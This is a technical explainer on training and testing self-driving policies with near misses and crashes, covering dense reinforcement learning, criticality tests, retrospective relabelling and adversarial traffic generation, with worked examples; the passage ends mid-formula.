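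Engineers can't apply the exact definition because they would need to know the value of every action, which is what the network is being trained to estimate. Feng and colleagues instead use a criticality measure that roughly estimates the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They call it an outer approximation, meaning it should include every state with a real chance of a crash in that time and may include some others.

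The practical test and the exact definition can give different results. Once a crash is unavoidable, no action changes the outcome, so the state is not critical by the exact definition if only the crash counts, but the one-second test still marks it as critical. It is more worrying that a one-second test may delete a state where a choice leads to a crash five seconds later, even though that state is critical by the exact definition.

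### A direct comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues first tested D2RL on a simple task whose only goal was to make an automated car crash. On a simulated three-lane highway, a network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the car over a distance of 400 metres. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes left or right or choose one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

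An experiment with dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL) compared a network trained on all the data with one trained only on critical states. D2RL deleted 80.5 percent of the episodes completely and 99.3 percent of all steps. The network trained on everything got stuck at the start and never learned to raise the crash rate, but the D2RL network learned to. Because the two networks differed only in their training data, this is good evidence that deleting uneventful steps can turn a failed training run into a successful one.

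However, the task was unusually well suited to deletion because the reward depended only on crashes, so it did not matter how the eight vehicles drove the rest of the time. In one of the resulting crashes, three vehicles surrounded the car together, which real drivers would hardly ever do.

### Training the traffic to measure a crash rate

Measuring how often a car would crash on real roads requires background vehicles that behave naturally most of the time, so the network controls much less in this task. At each critical moment, the criticality measure identifies the most dangerous background vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. A model built from recorded human driving controls everything else. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for the extra danger.

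The network earns a reward based on these weights:

r = −(1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0) × W_π × W_b

W_π is the episode's importance weight under the network being trained, and W_b is its weight under the policy that collects the data. The reward is never positive, so the network can only reduce the penalty for each recorded crash. It does this by making the manoeuvres that led to the crash more likely, which reduces W_π. A low average penalty means the weighted crash estimate has little variance, which is the goal of the training.

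This only works if a separate policy collects the data, which is called off-policy learning. If the network collected its own data, it could also reduce the penalty by avoiding crashes with large weights, and it couldn't learn that a manoeuvre causes crashes without trying it. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own data, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test environment underestimated how often the car crashed. They therefore used a fixed policy that chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 1 percent of the time and otherwise drives naturally.

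D2RL needs this policy because deleting non-critical steps does not create any crashes. In the highway experiments, D2RL kept between 0.18 and 0.30 percent of steps, which made critical steps roughly 330 to 560 times more concentrated. Each round of training collected 60,000 steps on 500 processor cores. If all of these were critical, and 0.22 percent of simulated steps were critical, the simulator had to run about 27 million steps per round, or 760 hours of driving.

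### How much faster the tests became

Feng and colleagues compared the number of tests needed in natural traffic with the number needed in the D2RL environment. They counted tests until the margin of error fell to 30 percent of the estimated crash rate. In natural traffic, this takes about 30 crashes at a 90 percent confidence level.

| Simulated highway test | Episodes deleted in training (%) | Steps deleted in training (%) | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with D2RL | Speed-up |
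|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, 2 lanes | 95.70 | 99.78 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 km, 2 lanes | 77.54 | 99.82 | 48 million | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 km, 3 lanes | 58.92 | 99.74 | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km, 3 lanes | 8.83 | 99.76 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

The share of deleted episodes falls steeply as trips get longer, because almost every long trip contains at least one critical moment. The share of deleted steps hardly changes. For long trips, selecting whole episodes would therefore do little to raise the share of critical moments in the training data, whereas deleting steps works at any trip length.

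The same environment, without retraining, also tested a second model of automated car about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic would. At a simulated German roundabout with heavy traffic, testing was about 2,400 times faster. In the two-lane 400-metre test, the weighted results matched natural traffic for the types and severity of crashes, and for the time to collision, distance and post-encroachment time in near misses.

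Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other traffic was virtual, and a simulator kept it synchronized with the real track with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The crash estimate reached the required precision after about 156 tests on a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and after 117 tests on the urban track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. In natural traffic, the same precision would have required an estimated 25 million tests for the highway loop and 21 million for the urban track.

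The upper end of the reported speed-up of 10³ to 10⁵ comes from these track results. The researchers simplified the models of natural traffic for the track, because even around 10,000 loops would have been too much work for a university group. The speed-up of 10⁵ therefore does not apply to the more realistic traffic models, where D2RL was usually about 2,000 times faster. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests examined its planning and control rather than its ability to detect other vehicles.

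### A variant that starts in critical states

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* presents a variant called dense reinforcement learning, or DenseRL. D2RL simulates whole episodes and then deletes most of their steps, whereas DenseRL starts its episodes in critical states, which avoids simulating the long approach to each one. DenseRL also learns off-policy, so the policy that collects the data can differ from the one being evaluated or improved.

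Starting in critical states changes how often the learner sees each situation, but not what happens after a given action there, so the learner can still estimate the value of each action correctly. It can't estimate the overall crash rate from these starts alone, because that rate depends on how often each starting state occurs in natural traffic.

DenseRL's definition of a critical state also includes states in which no available action changes the estimated value of a future crash. A state in which a crash is unavoidable therefore counts as critical, though D2RL's exact definition would exclude it. Like D2RL, DenseRL is used to test automated cars, so neither method shows whether dense learning produces a safer driver.

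### From testing the car to training it

Feng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their simulated near misses could speed up the training of automated vehicles, but left this for future study. According to Mcity, Feng also expected AI-based testing agents to help train the systems they test. Engineers can focus training on safety-critical states either by letting a driving policy practise against more dangerous traffic or by deleting the uncritical steps from the policy's own training data.

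The Michigan and Tsinghua researchers published a study on training the driving policy in *Nature Communications* in 2026. *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*, a July 2024 record on the research archive Zenodo, probably accompanies that study. It links to a code repository named Dense-Learning-for-AV-Training. The record's title suggests that the researchers wanted to solve the familiar problem of a driving policy that stops getting safer because it rarely fails any more.

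According to Michigan Engineering, the study's main finding is that it helps to train on both crashes and near misses. Engineers who find a fault usually add crash data, but in Liu's view this leaves out cases where the vehicle handled a dangerous situation successfully. The university reports that the vehicle's safety performance improved by 90 percent in tests at Mcity.

The 90 percent figure is based on the university's article, which does not specify the baseline, the policy, the simulator, the number of test runs or any measure of ordinary driving. The article describes an improvement of 90 percent in one place and of "up to 90%" in another. The second wording could refer to the best of several results.

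Measuring what near misses add requires a comparison with a policy trained on crashes alone. Suppose a policy crashes in 100 of every 10,000 test runs, training on crashes alone reduces this to 20, and adding near misses reduces it to 10. Adding near misses then cuts crashes by 50 percent. The 90 percent reduction from the original policy also includes the effect of training on crashes.

The amount of data could also distort the comparison. If near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, as Liu states, including them could make the training set far larger, and the improvement might come from the extra data rather than from near misses being especially useful. A fair comparison would train each policy on the same number of samples.

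A shorter version of Michigan Engineering's account, published by a research centre that helped fund the work, describes a method that generates near misses in simulation and prioritises them in training. The reported improvement may therefore combine the effects of new scenarios, more frequent training on near misses and the deletion of uneventful steps. Both versions also include a 99.9 percent reduction in the miles needed for testing. That figure comes from the group's earlier work and matches the thousandfold speed-up of D2RL, but it does not measure how much safer any driving policy became.

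### When the criticality test deletes the mistake

Dense learning depends on a test that finds all the states in which the policy's choices matter. Feng and colleagues accept measures other than their own, including one from NHTSA and one from the German research project PEGASUS, as long as the marked states include all the critical ones. A test with a short horizon can easily miss critical states when the learner is a driving policy.

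Suppose engineers use a one-second test to train a driving policy. The vehicle approaches a bend at 25 metres per second, and a stationary queue comes into view 45 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 52 metres to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash. If it had slowed to 23 metres per second before the bend, it would have stopped in 44 metres.

At 25 metres per second, the one-second test marks only the last 25 metres before the queue, so the policy would train only where even perfect braking has little effect. The program deletes the approach to the bend, where slowing down would have prevented the crash, and the first 20 metres after the queue comes into view. A vehicle that brakes as soon as it sees the queue hits it at about 9 metres per second, while one that waits until the test marks the state as critical hits it at about 18.

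The network might still learn to brake earlier, because a queue 45 metres away looks similar to one 25 metres away. It has much less information before the bend, where no queue is visible. Reconnecting the chain does not help, because it passes the penalty only to earlier states that the test kept. In the crash with 28 uncritical steps, D2RL could credit the first cut-in because that cut-in was itself critical. Penalising early mistakes that looked harmless at the time requires a different method, such as retrospective relabelling.

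A longer horizon catches more early mistakes but also keeps more uneventful driving. In dense city traffic, some road user could cause a crash within five seconds at almost any moment, so a test with a five-second horizon would delete very little. A moderately cautious test can still reduce variance substantially. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, keeping 0.7 percent of steps reduces the variance by a factor of at least 143, and keeping ten times as many still reduces it by a factor of at least 14. Engineers should err toward keeping too many steps, because an uncritical step only adds noise, while deleting a critical one removes information that the policy needs.

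Dense learning can also miss mistakes that develop gradually. Feng and colleagues allow engineers to treat a state as uncritical if the current action doesn't significantly affect the expected outcome. A driver who follows slightly too closely makes a choice every tenth of a second that barely changes the risk of a crash. A threshold could delete all of these choices, even though together they create the danger. GIGAFLOW avoids part of this problem by discarding experience according to its advantage, so it can keep a surprising step that a test based on distances and speeds would have deleted. However, it would also discard steps with very small effects.

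Feng and colleagues suggest that reachability analysis, which calculates where road users could get to within a given time, could improve the criticality test. It could make the test less likely to overlook a dangerous manoeuvre, but it still needs a time horizon, and it covers only the road users and manoeuvres that engineers have included. The D2RL experiments focused on surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, so accounting for pedestrians or sudden patches of ice would require additional models.

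These errors do less damage when dense learning is used only to test a car. If the criticality test misses a dangerous state, the background vehicles keep driving naturally there, and a crash can still happen at its natural frequency. The estimate remains unbiased in theory, although a few thousand tests would probably not include such a rare crash. In training, the program deletes the missed state even when a crash follows from it, so the policy never learns from its choice there.

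### What the deleted steps would have taught

A driving policy's choices matter even when no crash is near. On an empty road at 25 metres per second, a steering error that points the vehicle one degree off course moves it sideways about 0.4 metres every second. If the vehicle has 0.9 metres to spare, it leaves the lane after about two seconds. Under a one-second test, most of this drift could count as harmless.

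If the reward covers lane-keeping, progress and comfort as well as crashes, nearly every state is critical by D2RL's exact definition, since some action would make the outcome worse, so applying the definition strictly would delete almost nothing. To remove 99 percent of the steps, engineers have to judge criticality by crashes alone, and the policy then can't learn ordinary driving from the deleted steps.

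The D2RL environment for measuring crash rates avoids the problem by leaving ordinary driving to a separate model based on human behaviour. The network affects only the probability of one manoeuvre at critical moments, so training it cannot degrade the background vehicles' ordinary driving. Engineers could design an automated car similarly, with an existing planner for ordinary driving and a densely trained network that takes over in safety-critical states. The criticality test would then have to work on the road as well as in training. The network could do little if the test triggered too late, and it would control the car in situations it had never trained on if the test triggered too often.

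## Relabelling the moments before a crash

A driving log records a crash at the moment of impact, but the mistake that caused it usually came earlier, and the log doesn't mark when. Labelling only the impact as bad teaches the policy about a moment when it was too late to prevent the collision. Dense learning passes the penalty back along a shortened chain of steps, but skips any step that its criticality test deleted. Retrospective relabelling can change the label or reward of any earlier step.

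### The last avoidable moment

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian appears in its lane 40 metres ahead and stays there. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers 7.5 metres during the delay and 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14.1 metres, while braking, so it needs 21.6 metres to stop. The car would cover the other 18.4 metres in about 1.2 seconds, which is how long the policy has to react after the pedestrian appears.

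| Policy reacts after | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 18.4 m before the pedestrian |
| 1.0 s | Stops 3.4 m before the pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | Stops 0.4 m before the pedestrian |
| 1.5 s | Hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s |
| 2.0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 14 m/s |
| Never | Hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s, 2.7 s after the appearance |

Until 1.2 seconds, the policy could still coast for one more step and stop in time, so none of those steps alone caused the crash. After that, braking can only reduce the impact. Late braking is still worth learning, because a car slowed to 8 metres per second has less than a third of its original kinetic energy.

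The last moment when the crash can be avoided depends on what the car can do. On a wet road where it brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres to stop, and the policy has to react within 0.7 seconds. If the next lane is free, swerving may still avoid the crash when it is too late to stop.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to objects inserted in their path, uses the same braking limit of 8 metres per second squared. It counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking along the recorded path could prevent it. At the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, 22 percent of the samples in one dataset and 28 percent in the other counted as unavoidable. None did at longer look-ahead times. The criterion leaves out swerving, so some of those collisions may have been avoidable.

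### Spreading the penalty backwards

The simplest form of relabelling gives every step before the impact a reduced crash penalty. The full penalty is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount and k is the number of steps before the impact. With ten steps per second and a discount of 0.95, the last step before the impact receives 95 percent of the penalty. The last step at which the crash could be avoided, about 14 steps before the impact, receives 49 percent, and the step when the pedestrian appears receives 25 percent.

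Most of the blame therefore falls on steps where the policy could no longer prevent the crash. A lower discount factor makes this worse. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning driving policies, uses a factor of 0.8 for its corrective returns. If its steps also lasted a tenth of a second, the last step at which the policy could have avoided the crash would receive only 4 percent of the penalty.

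Reinforcement learning can correct for this by using each step's advantage instead of the raw penalty. Once the car can no longer stop, an accurate value network already predicts the crash, so the remaining steps receive little blame. The predicted value drops most around the last moment when the crash could be avoided, so the steps there receive most of the blame. But when crashes are rare, the network learns accurate values slowly.

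### Marking a fixed window

Engineers can also mark every step within a fixed time before the crash as unsafe. This needs no value network, but the length of the window matters a great deal. In the pedestrian example, a one-second window covers only steps at which the crash was already unavoidable. A two-second window includes about half a second in which the policy could still have stopped. A five-second window starts 2.3 seconds before the pedestrian appears, so nearly half of its labels mark driving at 15 metres per second on a clear road as unsafe, and a policy that learns this will brake on clear roads.

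Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, measured how window length affects learning, although their window runs forwards from a human intervention instead of backwards from a crash. A supervisor watches a prediction of where the simulated car will be over the next second and takes over if the car is about to crash or leave the road. The program then treats the supervisor's action as better than the policy's in the next few predicted states too, so one intervention labels several dangerous states that the car never entered.

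The best window in their driving simulator was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Shorter windows covered too few dangerous states, and much longer ones lowered the success rate. An action that suits the present state may be wrong half a second later. For instance, steering left is correct when an obstacle is ten metres ahead, but it may put the car in the oncoming lane if it continues too long.

Cai and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the policy's performance falls short of the human's. Under certain assumptions, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to

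√(ε + δ_label) + δ_state

Here ε is the remaining training error, δ_label measures how far the assumed labels differ from what the human would have done, and δ_state measures how far the labelled states differ from those the policy visits. A longer window reduces δ_state but increases δ_label. The experiment's results are consistent with this trade-off, but they measure success at reaching the destination, so they do not show whether the policies with long windows failed because they braked needlessly.

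### Re-driving the crash

A simulator can look for the last avoidable moment directly by going back to an earlier state, letting another driver take over, and checking whether the crash still happens. *Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019), a thesis on traffic simulation, identifies the first frame of each simulated accident in which an expert algorithm detects the conflict and the last frame from which that algorithm can still avoid the collision. Its program calculates a collision-free path from every frame between the two. At ten frames per second, the pedestrian example would give about a dozen such paths.

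The paths that start later turn more sharply, so the training data includes both gentle and drastic responses to the same conflict. *ADAPS* (2019) uses this method to train a driving policy. It also interpolates labels for positions between and beside the calculated paths and generates images from those positions, so one accident can produce many training examples.

The result depends on the driver that takes over. A skilled algorithm that knows every position exactly can avoid the crash from a later frame than the policy could, so the program may mark the crash as avoidable from a state where the policy could no longer avoid it. *XMind* (2026), a method for driving with language models, tests two simple drivers, one that follows the car ahead and one that always minimizes the immediate risk. It repeats the test under several traffic conditions and calls an action recoverable under a given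 condition if either driver avoids a collision afterwards. It then sorts actions into recoverable, dangerous and uncertain. The uncertain category lets engineers avoid giving confident labels to those actions.

Searching every frame of every failure is slow. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, use the value network to choose a single earlier state from which to retry. They work with a policy trained by self-play and set a threshold between the highest value in the period before the failure, V_max, and the value at the failure, V_f:

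V_threshold = V_max − ρ · (V_max − V_f)

The retry starts from the latest stored state whose value is at least the threshold. If the value fell from 0.9 to −0.7 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.1. Wei and colleagues explain that a retry cannot change the outcome if it starts after the decisive moment, and that starting long before that moment changes too much to isolate the decision.

The same policy retries from the chosen state in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The program keeps a retry only if it completes the task and causes no new or earlier accident for any other vehicle. It then repeats the retry with fresh random numbers to reject lucky successes, and trains the policy to imitate the retries that pass.

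This training used one billion simulated steps, 1 percent of the original self-play training, and gave the best scores on the BehaviorBench benchmark. However, most of the failures were timeouts in which the policy kept yielding and never went, and in the paper's example an aggressive retry fixes this. The result supports going back to an earlier decision but is weaker evidence about crashes, where the better retry will often be the more cautious one.

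### Replacing the recorded action

Once engineers know which moment to correct, they need to decide what the policy should have done. *RefineDrive* (2026) looks for a small correction, on the grounds that a capable policy often plans the right manoeuvre and fails through a limited deviation. The program finds the first collision for which the vehicle is at fault, then searches a bank of trajectories for a replacement. Because candidates may come from other scenes, it rechecks each one in the scene of the failure. It also discards failures in which it cannot locate the other object in the camera image, since the policy could not learn to react to an object that was not visible in its input.

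Small corrections do not help once a crash can no longer be avoided. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that a collision often results from decisions made several seconds earlier. Its method therefore searches for recoverable states before the failure and stores a better plan for each. In the paper's examples, the retrained policy changes its behaviour before the point of failure.

Takeovers supply a corrective action without any search, because someone has already driven the car out of danger. Recordings of real takeovers are rarely public, so Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulated them in CARLA for *TakeAD*. A rule-based planner that knows the exact position of everything in the simulator stands in for the human driver. It takes over for two seconds whenever it predicts a collision or its steering differs too much from the policy's. They collected between 5,800 and 8,600 samples in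 each of five rounds, on routes not used in the test.

Each round has two stages. The policy first imitates the planner's actions during takeovers, mixed with the original demonstrations. It then trains on pairs in which the planner's action is the preferred one and the policy's own action is the rejected one. A common loss for such pairs is

loss = −log σ(β · log π(a⁺) − β · log π(a⁻))

Here π(a⁺) and π(a⁻) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the preferred and the rejected action, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β at 1, the expression inside the logarithm is π(a⁺) / (π(a⁺) + π(a⁻)). If the policy gives braking a probability of 10 percent and coasting 90 percent, the loss is 2.3. If training reverses these probabilities, the loss falls to 0.1. Liu and colleagues use a variant that stops adjusting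 the probabilities once the planner's action is the most likely one.

On a benchmark of 220 difficult routes, the share that the policy completed on time and without violations rose from 25 to 41 percent. In the emergency-braking scenarios, the success rate rose from 37 to 57 percent. The average distance from the recorded trajectory also increased, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so the safer policy would have scored worse on an open-loop test. In a separate set of scenes with hidden hazards, which the policy had not trained on, its driving score rose from 68 to 77 out of 100.

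### Automatic critics

Waymo does something similar with its robotaxis, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A model called the Critic searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives to that behaviour and trains the driving model on them. It tests the new version in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, adds that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation, and that it looks for uncomfortable braking as well as danger.

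Neither account gives figures for how much the corrected labels improve safety. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure reflects the whole system, including a separate onboard layer that checks every planned trajectory. Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driver would be "grading its own homework". However, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model wrongly predicts how a cyclist will behave, the Critic may approve a correction that fails for the same reason.

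### Turning a bad trajectory into a negative example

A crash can also teach the policy what not to do, without anyone deciding what it should have done instead. The obvious way is to reverse the imitation loss, so that training pushes the policy away from the bad trajectory. *CARF* (2026), a study of robot learning, warns that this can make training unstable, because the policy can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by moving further away. When driving, a policy trained only to differ from a path into a pedestrian could drive into a wall instead. CARF stops pushing the policy away once it is far enough from the failure, and discards segments of failed runs that it cannot classify clearly.

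Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, apply a limited push to driving. Their model predicts future camera images together with the vehicle's path. For each recorded scene, they search a library of about 16,000 trajectories for ones that lie on average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human driver's path but fail a safety evaluation. They find at least one for 86 percent of the training samples. These failures are calculated using replayed traffic rather than taken from recordings of crashes.

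If a bad trajectory lies a distance a from the human path, and the policy's planned path lies a distance d from the bad trajectory, the loss is

max(0, 0.9a − d)

Suppose the bad trajectory is 0.8 metres from the human path. A plan 0.5 metres from the bad trajectory has a loss of 0.22, and a plan at least 0.72 metres away has zero loss. A plan that follows the human path exactly is 0.8 metres away, so the loss never pushes the policy off the human path. A second loss trains the model to rate the human path above the bad ones in the same scene.

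*DriveDPO* (2025) uses a similar principle to choose its rejected trajectories. It picks those that look human but are unsafe, because a policy that imitates people is most likely to produce them.

### Does the gain come from the labels or the penalty?

Corrective labels specify the action the policy should take, while negative examples penalize the action it took. Three of the studies trained versions that at least partly separate the two. In the table, "comparison" means a loss that compares a good action with a bad one. Zhang and colleagues did not test this loss without imitation.

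| Study and measure | Imitation alone | Comparison alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, trips completed (%) | 42 | 4 | 81 |
| Liu and colleagues, routes without violations (%) | 29.8 | 33.2 | 34.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, score on difficult scenes | 38.2 | – | 40.4 |

Combining imitation with comparison did best every time. When Cai and colleagues extended the corrective action to the predicted states but dropped the rejected action, the policy completed 36 percent of trips. When they kept the corrective action but replaced the rejected one with a random action, it completed 38 percent. Training therefore had to identify which of the policy's own actions was bad. But comparison without imitation was almost useless, probably because nothing kept the policy close to sensible driving.

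The differences in the second row are small, and the study gives no error margins for them. Each of the 220 routes counts for almost half a percentage point, so comparison alone beat imitation alone by only about seven routes.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave their model the same amount of extra training on human driving alone, which raised its score from 37.7 to 38.2. Extra training with negative examples raised it to 40.4, so about four fifths of that improvement came from the negative examples. However, they chose their settings on the same difficult scenes they used for these scores, and neighbouring settings scored as low as 39.0, so the real gain may be smaller.

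The improvement also had little to do with collisions. In the difficult recorded scenes, the score for avoiding collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6, while the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 88.7 to 94.4. The collision score also fell in the simulated follow-up scenes. When Zhang and colleagues let the model drive in closed loop in HUGSIM, the overall driving score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but the gain came from the easy scenes. In the two hardest groups, the score fell from 16.1 to 14.2 and from 12.6 to 10.8. Zhang and colleagues also show a case in which the retrained model drove into a stopped vehicle that the original model had slowed down for.

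### Penalties and checks without relabelling

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reduces failures without identifying when a mistake happened. During training, it penalises every planned path that leaves the drivable area, comes too close to another road user or changes speed too abruptly. The penalty for closeness is max(0, d_safe − d), where d is the distance to the other road user and d_safe is a chosen minimum. While driving, the system also creates alternatives to its preferred path by changing the heading and speed by 5 percent or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second and third choices, rates them all against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and takes the safest.

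They tested it on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded traffic. The number of plans that scored zero for colliding, leaving the drivable area or going the wrong way fell from 653 to 340. Most of this drop again came from staying on the road more often. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the other zero scores fell only from 205 to 186.

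Sural and Rajkumar did not test the penalties and the run-time check separately, but there is some reason to credit the check with much of the gain. Their penalty for leaving the drivable area uses a map whose cells are either 1 or 0. Moving a path slightly usually does not change this penalty, so it gives training no direction unless the software smooths the boundary. The run-time check can use such a map directly. However, it can only choose among the paths it has generated, and changing the speed or the path by a few percent would not prevent the crash when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead.

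These results support explicit penalties at least as strongly as retrospective labels for keeping a vehicle on the road. The takeover experiment, where the policy drove in closed loop and improved at emergency braking, is stronger evidence for relabelling. In that experiment, every failure had a corrective action recorded in the states that the policy itself had reached.

### Bad luck and invented corrections

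Suppose the pedestrian steps out only 20 metres ahead. The car reacts at once but still hits the pedestrian at 5 metres per second. Engineers can discard the episode as unavoidable, or they can label the car's earlier choice of speed as the mistake, since at 13 metres per second it would have stopped in 17 metres. They cannot tell from one crash which is right. The car's speed of 15 metres per second may be reasonable where people step out once in a million passes, but it is too fast outside a school at closing time. The label should depend on the risk at the time, which engineers can only estimate by testing the action against many possible continuations, including those in which nobody steps out.

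Other crashes leave the policy even less to learn. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most collisions came from aggressive simulated drivers who cut in too close, or who appeared directly behind the vehicle at a much higher speed and did not brake enough. The paper says the vehicle had no feasible way to avoid these collisions, and suggests that the program supplying the demonstrations should brake defensively or yield earlier. That may help with cut-ins, but braking when a fast car is approaching from behind makes the collision worse. A program that relabels crashes automatically would have to distinguish cut-ins from rear-end collisions.

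Corrective actions can be wrong too. A swerve that avoids the pedestrian in replayed traffic may fail on the road, where the pedestrian might jump back into the car's new path. *CRAFT* scores alternative actions against a simplified model of how other vehicles move, which cannot show whether a real driver would have made room. Wei and colleagues let the other vehicles react, but those vehicles all use the same driving policy, so a retry may succeed only because their behavior is predictable.

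Another problem is that the planner in the takeover experiment has information about hazards that the cameras cannot see. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the label trains the policy to brake when the cameras show only the van. Over many episodes, the policy could learn useful caution near parked vans or learn to stop for all of them.

Real takeovers avoid both problems because the driver's action did work on that road with those people. But the recording does not show what would have happened if the driver had left the policy in control. The policy might have braked a moment later and stopped safely, but the preference loss still treats its action as the worse one. The policy therefore learns to be over-cautious if the driver supervising it is.

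## Generating near misses and crashes in simulation

Relabelling requires failures, and a good driving policy seldom fails. Engineers can produce more failures in simulation by changing what another road user does in a recorded scene. The road layout and most of the traffic stay as they were in the real recording.

### From a recorded scene to a training example

Suppose a recording shows a van overtaking the policy's vehicle without incident. A program can turn it into a dangerous scene like this:

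1. The simulator runs the policy in the scene and stores the path it drives.
2. The program gives the van a new path that endangers the policy, such as a cut-in just ahead of it.
3. It discards the scene if the new path is implausible, for example because the van leaves the road, or if the policy could not have avoided the crash.
4. The policy trains on the remaining scenes, mixed with ordinary ones.
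5. The program starts again with the improved policy, which may now handle that cut-in but fail somewhere else.

Many methods leave out one of these steps. Some never check whether the policy could have escaped, and others generate their scenes only once.

### Why the danger has to be escapable

If the van cuts in so late that every possible action ends in the same crash, the policy cannot learn from the scene which action is better, and an imitation learner has no good action to copy. If the van cuts in slightly earlier, hard braking can still prevent the crash, so both kinds of learner can learn to brake hard.

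An early attempt to aim for such scenes is *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, which compares the policy to a pupil who learns most from tasks slightly beyond their present ability. A car with four others closing in from all sides, it points out, would practically have to take off to escape. Its background vehicles drive on a straight simulated highway and earn a reward that, apart from terms for steady speed and lane-keeping, is

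−1.5 · d_min + 10 · (f + g) − 0.01 · J_max

Here d_min is the smallest distance to the policy's vehicle, f is the number of frames in which a background vehicle obstructs it, and g is a bonus for coming closer than before. J_max is the largest impulse in a collision, which is roughly mass times change in speed. If the simulator measures it in newton-seconds, a bump that changes the speed of a 1,500-kilogram car by 1 metre per second subtracts 15 points, and a crash that changes it by 10 metres per second subtracts 150. Obstructing the car for one frame adds 10 points. The background vehicles therefore gain more by obstructing the policy's vehicle than by ramming it, although a light bump can still bring a net gain.

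Over 15 rounds of alternating training, the policy collided less and less with the fully trained background vehicles. The paper shows this only as curves and does not separately test ordinary driving.

Newer methods check directly whether the policy's vehicle could escape. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) hold the attacking vehicle's path fixed and search for the path that keeps the policy's vehicle furthest from it. They reject the scene if no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15 percent of attacks. In the remaining scenes, the escape path becomes the training label. Because the search uses the attacker's future path, some of these escapes may need more foresight than a driver could have.

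### Opponents that learn along with the policy

CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), a method from 2023, samples possible paths for another vehicle from a model that predicts traffic. It then selects a path that would probably lead to a collision with the policy's vehicle, based on how the policy recently drove through the same scene. The traffic model never changes, so CAT finds few new attacks once the policy can handle the ones the model tends to produce.

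*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which also trains the traffic model. For each candidate path, the program estimates the total reward J that the policy would earn against it, and selects the path with a probability proportional to

exp(−J / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the program favours the most damaging attacks. Suppose the policy would score 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6 against three candidate paths, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. With τ at 0.1, the program selects these paths 72, 27 and 1 percent of the time, respectively. With τ at 5, it selects them almost equally often, and with τ close to zero, it always selects the first, against which the policy scores lowest.

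In the experiments, a temperature of 0.1 worked best. Always choosing the worst attack produced worse policies, probably because the attacks were too hard for them early in training. High temperatures made the attacks little better than random variation.

Because J includes progress and comfort, the attacker also benefits from making the policy stall at a junction or leave its route. After each round of selection, the program uses the same kind of pairwise loss as the takeover experiment to train the traffic model, raising the probability of the more damaging of two candidate paths. A penalty for moving away from the original traffic model keeps the attacks fairly plausible.

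The tests used recorded Waymo scenes in MetaDrive, a simulator that gives positions instead of camera images to the policy. Averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms, policies trained on recorded traffic alone crashed in 20.9 percent of ordinary scenes, compared with 15.9 percent for policies trained with ADV-0. Training with ADV-0 also raised route completion in ordinary scenes from 69.2 to 74.2 percent. Against CAT's attacks, which the ADV-0 policies had not trained on, they crashed in 27.1 percent of scenes, compared with 36.8 percent for policies trained on recorded traffic alone.

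The gains extended to real recordings with very short times to collision, hard braking or unusual paths. When the other vehicles could react, the near-miss rate in these scenes was 63 percent after ADV-0 training and 90 percent after training on recorded traffic. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing planners, from 35.7 to 26.3 percent and from 39.6 to 30.5 percent, but somewhat lowered their efficiency.

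The paper adds a theoretical guarantee for real traffic, on the assumption that real traffic does not differ too much from the original traffic model:

J_real ≥ J_adv − (√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √D

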